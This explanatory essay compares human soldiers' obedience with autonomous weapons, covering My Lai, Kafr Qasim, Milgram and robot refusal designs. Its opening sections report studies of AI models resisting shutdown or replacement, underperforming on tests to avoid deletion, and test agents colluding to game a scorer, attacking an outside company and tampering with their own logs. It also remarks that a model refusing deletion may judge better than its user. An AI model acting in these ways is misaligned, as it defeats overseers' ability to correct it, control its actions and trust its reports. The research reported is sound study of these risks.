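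The most detailed test recorded which software tools models used as well as what they said. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut itself down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistakes. Models resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, often while promising to comply, and in 70% of those cases the step the person needed never happened. Resistance rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

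The overall rate includes some mild behaviour, such as protesting and then complying, or handing the decision back to the human. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43% of its cases, which a cautious designer might want a weapon to do.

### A drive to survive, or a job to finish

A model may resist shutdown because of what would happen to it, or because it has work to finish. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with pairs of scenarios that posed the same decision but changed who stood to lose. The table shows how often models resisted or cheated.

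| Decision | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a knowledge test honestly | 5% when the score has no consequences | 24% when a high score means replacement and deletion |
| Label examples for training a lie detector | 7% when it will monitor someone else | 21% when it will monitor the model itself |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% in the ordinary case | 54% when the memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes |
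| Accept a cost cut | 64% when the cut removes an ordinary tool | 51% when it removes the model |

The first two rows suggest that some models act differently when their own future is at stake. The last two suggest that much of what looks like self-preservation is an attempt to protect something else, such as a clinic's only notes. A model that refuses to delete those notes may have better judgement than the person who asked it to.

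The models' stated reasons were also mixed. In the runs where they resisted, they cited their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%. Stated reasons can be wrong, but these changed sensibly with the scenarios. When the threat was restrictions rather than permanent deletion, resistance that cited the model's own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all runs, while resistance that cited the task stayed at 12%.

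Suppose a ceasefire begins and a commander orders a robot sentry to shut down, but it stays on. The reason would matter to the army. If the robot stays on because the road still needs guarding, telling it that another unit has taken over might be enough to get it to shut down. That wouldn't help if it stays on to avoid deletion. In either case, the robot is equally dangerous to a farmer who believes the ceasefire has made the road safe.

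Models might learn survival-oriented behaviour from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) suggests this explanation after finding such behaviour in a simulated world where nobody had programmed it. Deliberate training can also produce it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. When a user later asked the model, acting as a university help-desk assistant, for a short note about an incident, it recommended keeping itself available.

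One objection is that researchers contrived these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found that none gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. It rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence was flawed, not that the danger was unlikely.

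More ordinary conditions seem to produce less of this behaviour. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models routine office and computing tasks in which a shortcut was available, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's budget. The shortcut broke the rules in most versions. Models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Making it impossible to finish the task honestly raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that their existence was at stake had no comparable effect, so in this test they seemed to take shortcuts more to finish the task than to preserve themselves.

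Arkin's claim that a robot need not protect itself is still true, because the lowest rates in these tests are close to zero. But an army can't assume that a machine has no self-interest just because it is a machine. It would have to test the particular model, and again after every update. None of these experiments put a model in control of a gun, so they show little about how an armed model would behave in combat. They also matter much less for a simple weapon that follows fixed rules, because it can't plan for its own future.

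### Agents that cheated together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, language models that act through software tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

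The test involved breaking into certain programs, but Hugging Face was not among the targets, and agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, which led to the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

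Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, so the behavior looks less like a survival instinct than the pursuit of a score that had stopped measuring what the designers wanted. A robot sentry that earned points for each attacker it reported might similarly learn to report farmers as attackers.

The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and a reader on the forum LessWrong criticised the company for such restrictive terms. But the attack on an outside company is harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody had designed the test to provoke it. An earlier METR report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After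 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Methods of cheating spread quickly among the agents in OpenAI's test, according to METR. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the exchange, and most messages that shared information were about ways to cheat. Agents with many different tasks then worked together on cheats that would help them all. The investigation doesn't show how many would have cheated alone, because many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the others.

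These agents were not weapons, but their cooperation suggests that armies could miss some behavior if they test robots one at a time. A robot sentry that behaves well alone on a test range might behave differently in a group of fifty that exchange messages. Human soldiers also imitate each other, so a recruit who behaves well in training might behave differently after joining a brutal squad.

### One lapse or a thousand

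Soldiers also depart from what their commanders intend. They panic, misunderstand, steal and take revenge, and some of the troops in the 2006 survey admitted abuses their orders did not require. But people sometimes depart from instructions for good reasons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. His instructions were to report an attack. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

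A machine that followed Petrov's instructions perfectly would have reported an attack. The Patriot crews show that human judgement doesn't always supply the missing common sense, especially with one minute to decide and training that discourages doubt. Still, another officer might have chosen differently from Petrov, and another crew might have waited before shooting at the Tornado, whereas robots running the same software would be more likely to all make the same choice.

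A fault in shared software can appear in every unit at once, a problem known as correlated failure, whereas a soldier's lapse is usually isolated. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighter jets on their first deployment to the Pacific. All of their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the International Date Line because of a fault that testing had missed.

An invented example shows how averages can hide this danger. Suppose an army has 1,000 checkpoints, each guarded by one soldier who has a 1% chance every month of wrongly shooting someone. If the soldiers' mistakes are independent, there will be about ten such shootings a month, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose that robots replace the soldiers, and that every month there is a 1% chance that a shared fault makes every robot wrongly shoot someone. The average is still ten a month, but it now comes from rare months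 in which 1,000 people are shot. The army would have about a 55% chance of getting through the first five years without a wrongful shooting, and could reasonably mistake that record for proof that the robots were safe.

An enemy would have a strong reason to look for such a fault. Scharre describes several methods, including hacking, sending false data, and exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour. If every robot holds fire until someone shoots at it, for example, attackers can safely walk up to all of them. Enemies can deceive or bribe soldiers too, but usually only one person or unit at a time.

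Real robots would probably fall between independent soldiers and perfect copies. Language models can behave differently from one run to the next. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a single OpenAI model, yet at least one agent decided not to take part. An army could also run different software in different units, although this would cost more and might not help if the robots learned bad behavior from each other.

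Defenders of robots can reasonably reply that engineers can also correct a shared fault everywhere at once. Suppose the 1,000 robots all misidentify a particular kind of hoe, causing ten shootings a month at scattered checkpoints. If the army identifies the problem after the first death and updates every robot the next day, it may prevent nearly all the others. Shared software is therefore safer when a fault appears in one place first, but more dangerous when something triggers it everywhere before anyone can react.

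The army also has to find the right correction and be willing to make it. The standby order after the Tornado's loss applied to Patriot units generally, and it contributed to the accident that killed White. Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, eleven years before the shootings, but his warning had no effect. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. They did not fire again during the invasion, and Hawley thought it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

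## What soldiers do with unlawful orders

A soldier who refuses to take part in a massacre also departs from what a commander intended. Human Rights Watch warned that an abusive leader with robots would no longer have to fear such refusals. How much protection civilians would lose depends on how often soldiers refuse now and what their refusals achieve.

### The duty to disobey

In the early twentieth century, a leading textbook held that commanders alone were responsible for crimes they ordered. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* (Garraway, 1999) traces how that view changed. In 1921 a German court ruled that soldiers could normally assume an order was lawful, but not when everybody, including the accused, knew it was against the law.

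After the Second World War the Allies set a stricter rule for the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders. Acting on orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce the sentence. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated this as the fourth Nuremberg principle, under which an order is no excuse "provided a moral choice was in fact possible". According to Cassese's *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, the Commission took the idea of moral choice from the tribunal's judgment.

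The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has a more detailed rule. Under Article 33, a person who commits a war crime on orders is still guilty unless three things are all true:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful, meaning plainly criminal.

Under the Rome Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. Garraway, a British Army lawyer who helped negotiate the treaty, expects the defence of superior orders to succeed very rarely. His example is a private who fires army-issued ammunition without knowing that the bullets expand in the body and are illegal. A soldier who shoots prisoners on orders could not use the defence.

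Some critics saw Article 33 as a retreat from Nuremberg. Garraway replies that the Nuremberg rule was written for major war criminals, and that later judges had already accepted that subordinates lacked criminal intent if they could not reasonably have known an order was illegal. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, bases the defence on "instinctive obedience". On that reading, the law makes a small allowance for people who obey by reflex, as armies train them to do.

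### The black flag at Kafr Qasim

The best-known statement of manifest unlawfulness comes from an Israeli trial. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police killed 49 Arab citizens of Israel at the village of Kafr Qasim, by Al-Monitor's count (2016). The army had announced that afternoon that the curfew would start earlier, and the victims were coming home from work and hadn't heard about the change.

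Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded the battalion, testified that he had asked his superior, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, what to do about such people. According to Malinki, Shadmi answered that he wanted no sentimentality and no arrests. Shadmi denied that they had discussed the returning workers. Malinki then ordered his men to shoot anyone outside during the curfew.

Other officers in the area received similar orders and did not carry them out. One refused on his own initiative, and another let his platoon commanders use their own moral judgement. Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan, whose platoon did the killing, claimed that he had no choice. The court later cited such refusals when it rejected his claim.

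Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that manifest unlawfulness "should fly like a black flag above the order given". He meant "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart", not illegality that only lawyers can detect. Soldiers did not have to examine the legality of every order, and could not disobey one merely because they felt it might be illegal. The court convicted eight men and sentenced them to between seven and 17 years, but after appeals and pardons they were all free by November 1959. Another court fined Shadmi one Israeli cent for extending the curfew without authority.

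Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* points out that "manifest" in Halevy's test can mean two things. If it means clearly illegal, a colonel who tells a driver to break the speed limit has given a manifestly unlawful order, and lawyers are the best judges of such cases. If it means morally repulsive, the speeding order doesn't qualify, and lawyers are no better than privates at recognizing manifestly unlawful orders.

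The difference matters because lawyers now approve many attacks in advance. In May 2023 an Israeli airstrike on the homes of three Islamic Jihad leaders also killed ten civilians. Eli Bachar, a former legal adviser to Israel's security service, wrote that black flags flew over the order. Ran Goren, a retired general and fighter pilot, had defended the strike a few days earlier, arguing that pilots could rely on the chain of command and its lawyers, and that their consciences would alert them to a true black flag without their having to look for it. An article in Just Security doubts that this is still true. If an intelligence officer only supplies facts, a lawyer only approves the plan and a pilot only releases the missile, nobody may feel responsible for the deaths.

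According to the same author, soldiers, like autonomous weapons, can't legally reconsider the merits of each order, but unlike the weapons, they can be revolted by an order.

### Punishment either way

A soldier has to judge an order when it arrives, and a court may later disagree.

| | Court finds the order lawful | Court finds the order unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier obeyed | No offence | Guilty if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or its illegality was plain |
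| Soldier refused | Guilty of disobedience | No offence, but the soldier may have had to prove the illegality |

Time's *The Clamor Over Calley*, written about an American trial in 1971, reports that US military law presumed a soldier who refused an order guilty until the soldier proved the order illegal, a defence that rarely succeeded. Refusing in battle was even riskier, because superiors had executed more than one soldier on the spot, though the military code did not authorise it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges in a teaching text that the duty to refuse is simple to state but much harder to carry out.

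The penalty for refusing also tends to be more immediate and more certain than the penalty for obeying. Suppose a soldier expects a 50% chance of one year in prison for refusing an order to shoot civilians, and a 2% chance of 20 years for obeying. The expected punishment is six months for refusing and just under five months for obeying. So a soldier who cared only about avoiding prison would shoot, even though the sentence for murder is twenty times as long. Refusing is good evidence that the soldier cares about something else.

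Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz (1976), in *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up*, ask what defence a soldier has if he refuses an order in good faith but is wrong about the law. They argue that armies should reward justified disobedience as they reward other acts of courage.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam. An Army inquiry led by Lieutenant General William Peers counted at least 175 to 200 dead there from American testimony alone, according to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*. Army criminal investigators estimated 347, and a second company may have killed up to 90 more nearby.

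It is still unclear who, if anyone, first ordered the killing of civilians. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who commanded the operation, told at least one company commander to burn houses, kill livestock and destroy food, and gave no instructions for protecting civilians. Captain Ernest Medina then briefed C Company, which had just held a memorial service for its dead. Peers found that the briefing added an element of revenge and led the men to believe that only the enemy would be in the hamlet.

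Lieutenant William Calley, one of Medina's platoon leaders, testified that Medina had told them to kill every living thing. Medina testified that when somebody asked about women and children, he said not to kill them. Judge Quinn noted in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), the judgment on Calley's appeal, that other witnesses gave some support to each version.

The company met no resistance. Private Paul Meadlo was guarding 30 to 40 villagers when Calley told him "You know what to do" and walked away. Meadlo did not realise that Calley meant him to kill them. When Calley came back and said he wanted them dead, the two men opened fire. Calley ordered another group of villagers into a ditch outside the hamlet, and he and Meadlo shot them too. Private James Dursi refused Calley's order to fire. When Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun, Calley used his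 own rifle.

Soldiers also committed several rapes, which nobody claimed to have ordered, so orders don't explain everything that happened. But obedience also saved some lives. At around 9.20 a.m. Medina told another platoon to stop the killing. Its men, who had already killed at least 50 people, obeyed at once and sent the remaining 50 to 60 villagers away unharmed. Calley's platoon, which may not have received that order, seems to have gone on killing for about another hour.

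### The helicopter crew

Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, was supporting the operation. He marked the positions of wounded civilians with smoke and asked by radio for medical help, but at least one request reached Barker as a report of enemy bodies with equipment. Seeing people still alive in the ditch, Thompson landed and asked a sergeant about helping them. The sergeant replied that the only way to help was to kill them, which Thompson took for a joke. After the helicopter took off, his crew chief saw a sergeant shooting into the ditch.

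Thompson landed again when he saw American troops approaching a bunker with civilians inside. His door gunner testified that Thompson told the crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the civilians during the rescue. A lieutenant on the ground said the only way to get the civilians out was with a hand grenade. Thompson told him to hold his men where they were and coaxed out 12 to 16 people. Another pilot flew them to safety. Later Thompson's crew took a slightly wounded boy from the ditch to hospital.

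Thompson had received no order to kill anyone. He belonged to an aviation unit and did not answer to Medina or Calley, which may have made it easier for him to intervene. He also reported the killings to his own commander, who told Barker. Barker then had an officer radio Medina to make sure there was no unnecessary killing, but most of the victims were already dead.

### Concealment and trial

Officers at every level from company to division helped hide the massacre, some deliberately and some through negligence. Medina reported that artillery and helicopters had killed 20 to 28 civilians. The brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, ordered troops back to count the bodies, but the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, cancelled the order. Henderson then ran what Peers called a pretence of an investigation. By his own account, he asked a group of 30 to 40 soldiers whether they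 had seen any atrocities, and accepted their answer that they had not. An Army photographer held back his pictures of the victims, and an Army reporter wrote a false story.

The account that finally got attention came from Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran outside the chain of command who had heard rumours and gathered evidence himself. He wrote to the Secretary of Defense in March 1969. That November, twenty months after the massacre, photographs of it and newspaper stories by Seymour Hersh made it public.

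According to Goldstein and colleagues, military prosecutors charged 25 people with crimes at My Lai or in the cover-up. Six stood trial, and only Calley was convicted. Courts-martial acquitted Medina and Henderson. The Army dropped the charges against Koster but demoted him by one rank. Calley received a life sentence for murdering 22 people. Officials cut the sentence to 20 years and then to ten, and he was out on parole by 1975.

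Calley's main defence was that he had followed Medina's orders. The trial judge told the jury that a soldier must respond to orders "not as a machine, but as a person". Even if Medina had given the order, Calley was guilty if he knew it was unlawful, or if someone "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. His lawyers wanted a more lenient test, based on a person of the "commonest understanding". Quinn answered that either test led to the same result, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known he could not kill these people. Chief Judge Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, thought the existing test was too strict for combat, partly because it punished people whose training had made them reluctant to challenge a superior.

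### Obedience in the laboratory

My Lai doesn't show how many people would obey in general, since the soldiers had recently lost friends and may have disagreed about what their orders were. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried to measure obedience under controlled conditions at Yale University in the early 1960s. He told volunteers they were helping to study memory. Each played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

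Psychiatrists Milgram consulted beforehand predicted that about one person in a thousand would reach 450 volts. In the first published version of his experiment, 26 of 40 men did. Milgram then varied the situation.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
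| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refused to go on | 10% |
| Somebody else gave the shocks while the volunteer did a lesser task | 93% |

When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, some volunteers secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Soldiers who aim high or search a house carelessly may be doing something similar, and their commanders may never find out. In the last row, almost everyone obeyed when somebody else pressed the switch, which fits the worry about the pilot, the lawyer and the intelligence officer.

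Ethics rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. Of 40 people, 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. Seeing one other teacher refuse made little difference, so the large effect Milgram found may require two refusers, or may be less reliable than it looks. A 2017 Polish version also stopped well short of 450 volts, and 90% of its 80 participants pressed every switch the experimenter asked them to.

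Psychologists disagree about why these people continued. Milgram thought they had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and become instruments of the experimenter. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that they identified with the experimenter's scientific cause and believed they were doing something worthwhile. They point out that the fourth phrase, the one most like a military order, worked worst, and that nobody who heard it in Burger's study continued. But people heard it only after resisting three times, so they may have been the most determined to stop.

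Other critics question whether the volunteers believed the shocks were real. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only a little over half said they had fully believed the learner was in pain, and a later analysis of his records found that those who believed it were more likely to refuse. The 65% obedience rate may therefore be too high for people who think the harm is real.

My Lai offers some support for both explanations of obedience. Calley said he obeyed because the army had taught him to throughout his career, which is close to Milgram's view. But Medina's briefing had also given the men a cause, revenge on the enemy, as Haslam and Reicher would expect. If they are right, teaching soldiers when they may disobey won't be enough when the army has also taught them to hate the villagers.

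It is hard to say whether trained troops would obey more or less than Milgram's volunteers. Soldiers have drilled in obedience for months, depend on their comrades, and face prison for refusing, while the volunteers could leave without penalty. But soldiers also learn some law of war, know that the bullets are real, and usually have more than an hour to think about what they might have to do. Milgram's experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes people more or less obedient than of how many soldiers would obey an order to shoot a farmer.

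### What American troops say they would do

Carpenter, who had earlier argued that robots would be no more trustworthy than their commanders, directs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which in June 2025 surveyed 818 active-duty members of the US forces about unlawful orders. *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, Asia Times, 2025) reports that only 9% said they would obey any order, while 9% did not know and 2% declined to comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the remaining 80% as understanding their duty to disobey unlawful orders.

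Far fewer, between a third and a half, said they would disobey specific orders to torture prisoners, kill civilians by shooting or starvation, or attack a city with a nuclear bomb. When the question about the bomb came first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first thought and written about unlawful orders. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. These changes are modest, but an army could produce them at almost no cost. The brigade in Iraq also became more willing to report crimes after a short ethics course.

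On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or in intelligence released a video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". One of the six, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said serving troops had told her they worried about their own liability for strikes on boats in the Caribbean, whose crews the government accused of smuggling drugs.

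People answering a survey don't have a commander watching them. Carpenter calls it a "murkier question" whether the troops would really disobey, and the psychiatrists' failed prediction is a reason to be cautious about predicting refusal. Some respondents may also have been thinking of less direct methods than open refusal, since they mentioned asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave and "becoming violently ill".

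### How much a few refusals can do

If each member of a ten-person squad has an independent one-third chance of refusing to shoot a group of villagers, the chance that all ten obey is less than 2%. But the villagers may still die, because one willing soldier with a rifle can kill them. Dursi and Maples refused to take part in the murders at the ditch, but they do not seem to have saved anyone there.

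Refusal can prevent more killing when the person refusing commands other soldiers. If a government orders a hundred officers to massacre a village each, and a fifth of them refuse, about twenty villages may survive, at least until replacements arrive. Refusals may also spread. The criminologist Eva Whitehead studied real cases and found that when some troops disobey, others find the courage to do the same, especially if the first ones do it openly. A soldier who won't shoot is also a potential witness, though armies can keep witnesses quiet, as the long silence about My Lai shows.

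A leader who expects some soldiers to refuse an unlawful order has to pick willing units, hide the operation's purpose, or abandon it. Armies have sometimes refused to fire on their own people, so leaders have reason to fear refusal. That fear restrains them only because they can't be sure in advance who will obey. The same curfew policy led to a massacre in Kafr Qasim, while officers elsewhere held their fire. Robot sentries running the same software would probably have fired in every village or in none.

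## How a machine could refuse an unlawful order

Whether those robots fired would depend on their design. In *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Sandvik and Lohne (2015) doubt that a robot could refuse an order at all. They say that a soldier can reject an illegal command because he has free will, and that a robot cannot.

Sandvik and Lohne dispute the claim by supporters of autonomous weapons that such machines would at least end wartime rape, since robots feel no lust or rage. They reply that armies also use rape deliberately, as a weapon against civilians. During the Bosnian War of 1992 to 1995, for example, the rape of an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 women was part of a campaign of ethnic cleansing. The Rome Statute's definition of rape includes penetration with any object, so a machine could commit the act, and people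 who can programme a robot to kill can also programme it to rape.

The argument about programming is strong, but the one about free will is weaker, because a machine can refuse an instruction without having free will. An overloaded lift does this, in a plain sense, when it won't move. Johnson, who holds that intentions come from freedom, would say that the lift made no choice and deserves no praise. That matters when deciding whether a machine deserves credit, but the villagers only need the shooting not to happen. Free will doesn't guarantee that, since Meadlo presumably had it when he fired.

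Anyone who can edit a robot's software can add, weaken or delete its refusal to follow unlawful orders, while a colonel can threaten a soldier who refuses but can't remove the soldier's reluctance. Two designs show how a robot's refusal might work and where somebody could get around it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". Arkin's laboratory was already working on software that would refuse such orders. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years for the project.

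The ethical governor takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it can block the attack. It has four inputs:

- the proposed attack
- the sensors' classification of the target, with a measure of how certain it is
- intelligence from the military's network
- a set of rules, some of which forbid attacks and some of which require them

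The prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. One forbids attacks on hospitals, for example. The obligations come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys inside a marked area. The governor then goes through four checks:

1. The robot must be certain enough about what the target is. Somebody sets this threshold before the mission. If the robot falls short of it, it holds fire and may move to get a better look.
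2. No prohibition may apply. A single one blocks the attack. If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies that person as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. At least one obligation must apply. Otherwise the robot holds fire, even if the target is lawful.
4. The expected damage must be acceptable. The software searches through the available weapons and release positions for the least harmful combination that would still work, and gives up if even that would do too much damage.

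The third check is stricter than the law, which often lets a soldier shoot an enemy fighter without a specific order. Arkin and colleagues want every killing to rest on a written obligation, partly so that investigators could trace the killing to whoever wrote or approved that obligation. The operator must read each obligation, tick a box to accept it, and finally type his or her name.

The fourth check depends on a score from 1 to 5 for the attack's military importance. In the prototype, a score of 1 allowed no harm to civilians or their property, 2 allowed low harm, 3 and 4 allowed medium harm, and 5 allowed high harm. Arkin's team invented these values for demonstration, but any real version would need something similar, and a commander who gave every target a 5 would disable most of the check without changing the code.

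Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The drone's other software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because a rule protected cultural property. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. These tests show that the logic works when the robot has correctly identified what its sensors detect, which the team called a major assumption of the research.

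### The curfew order

Suppose a major orders a robot to shoot anyone on the road during a curfew, as at Kafr Qasim. Arkin's robot doesn't take spoken orders, so an officer enters the order as an obligation for the mission. A group of labourers then comes home on bicycles, unaware of the curfew. The robot's sensors classify them as civilians. The obligation applies to them, but so does the prohibition on attacking civilians, and one prohibition is enough to block an attack. The robot holds fire, which Dahan's platoon did not do, and reports the conflict to its operator.

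The major may then try to overrule it. In Arkin's design, an override reverses the governor's decision:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | Robot holds fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | Robot can fire |
| Fire | No | Robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Robot holds fire |

One person can stop the robot from firing, but it takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, to make it fire against the governor's decision. The operator must also acknowledge each rule the attack would break. The robot then notifies military lawyers and international authorities.

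Arkin and colleagues write that this kind of override could lead to atrocities, and that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". They considered an override because the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the law of war and bear the guilt.

Requiring two people protects civilians from a rogue operator, but much less from a criminal order, because the second person may have given it. The automatic message is probably the better safeguard. Officers concealed the My Lai massacre for more than a year, which would have been harder if a machine had sent an outside lawyer a message within seconds. However, an army that planned to kill civilians would have a reason to disconnect the transmitter first.

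Even without the override, a robot can fire wrongly when its information is false, so Arkin and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that it "can only err on the side of not firing". Suppose the major, unable to overrule the robot, files a false intelligence report saying that tonight's cyclists are fighters dressed as labourers. The governor is meant to use such reports to update its estimate of what a target is.

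With invented numbers, say that the robot's own sensors give a 5% chance that the cyclists are fighters, and that the threshold for attacking is 90%. The effect of the report depends on how often the robot assumes that headquarters would call civilians fighters. If it assumes that this happens once in 200 times, and that headquarters always reports real fighters, the new estimate is:

(5 × 200) / (5 × 200 + 95) = 91%

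The robot fires. If it assumes that headquarters is wrong or lying once in ten times, the estimate is:

(5 × 10) / (5 × 10 + 95) = 34%

The robot holds fire. In both cases, it correctly applies the same prohibition on attacking civilians. The cases differ in the number the army has chosen for how much the robot doubts its superiors.

Arkin and colleagues say that when a robot acts on beliefs that people gave it, the people who designed, deployed and commanded it are responsible, because they controlled those beliefs. This would help a prosecutor assign blame, but it wouldn't protect the cyclists.

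### A robot that questions its instructions

The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz approached refusal through conversation. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a small humanoid robot that takes spoken instructions and checks five conditions before it accepts one:

1. Knowledge: the robot has a procedure for the task.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do the task.
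3. Timing: it can do the task now, given its other goals.
4. Authority: the speaker's role obliges the robot to obey.
5. Permissibility: the task doesn't violate a norm.

Together, the last two conditions mean that the robot adopts a goal if someone with the relevant authority obliges it to and no norm permits it to decline. A supervisor can give it ordinary tasks, but certain tasks must come from an administrator. The robot may decline any unsafe task, which the designers defined as one that might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

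Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* describes a demonstration in which a person told a robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot's sonar detected no surface ahead to stand on, so it declined and explained why. When the person repeated the instruction, the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot agreed, and when told again to walk forward, it stepped off the table into the person's arms.

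The promise worked because the designers had allowed exceptions to the safety rule, and the robot accepted the person's word as grounds for one. Trusting someone's word is sensible with a friendly researcher, but it would also let a dishonest commander get around the rule by lying.

Suppose this robot has a gun and receives the same curfew order. The order meets the first four conditions because the robot has a procedure for shooting, the gun works, nothing else is more urgent, and the major is its superior. The order fails the fifth because shooting the cyclists would harm them, so the robot declines. But as written, the rule would also let the robot decline to shoot a man who was firing at a school, so any army would have to add an exception for lawful targets. The major could then say that the cyclists have rifles under their coats, and if a superior's word is enough to establish an exception,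 the robot would fire.

Designers could require the robot to check such claims itself, perhaps by looking for the rifles or asking another unit. This would catch some lies, but no sensor can check a claim that the cyclists planted a bomb last week. Soldiers have much the same problem, since a pilot who bombs a house usually has to trust somebody else's account of who is inside.

Briggs and Scheutz presented their robot as a proof of concept and had written some of its explanations by hand. In a later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues still describe the conversations in which robots reject commands as "rudimentary".

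### Recognising an unlawful order

The curfew order is an easy case because it explicitly calls for shooting people who have only come home late. Many criminal orders are less explicit. "Clear the village" could mean helping people to leave before a battle, or killing them. Even Meadlo, who knew Calley and was standing next to him, misunderstood "You know what to do". A robot would need a lot of context to interpret such an order. That context might include the fact that the company lost men the day before, that the captain has been talking about revenge, and that nobody has arranged trucks to take the villagers anywhere.

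Some orders are unlawful because of their purpose. An army may lawfully close a road to food trucks for a day to let a convoy through. If it gives the same order every day for three months to starve the town, it is committing a war crime. A robot that checks each day's order separately would classify each one as lawful. Similarly, machines that each follow their own rules could together carry out a massacre if one collects addresses, another tracks the people who live there, and a third fires at coordinates.

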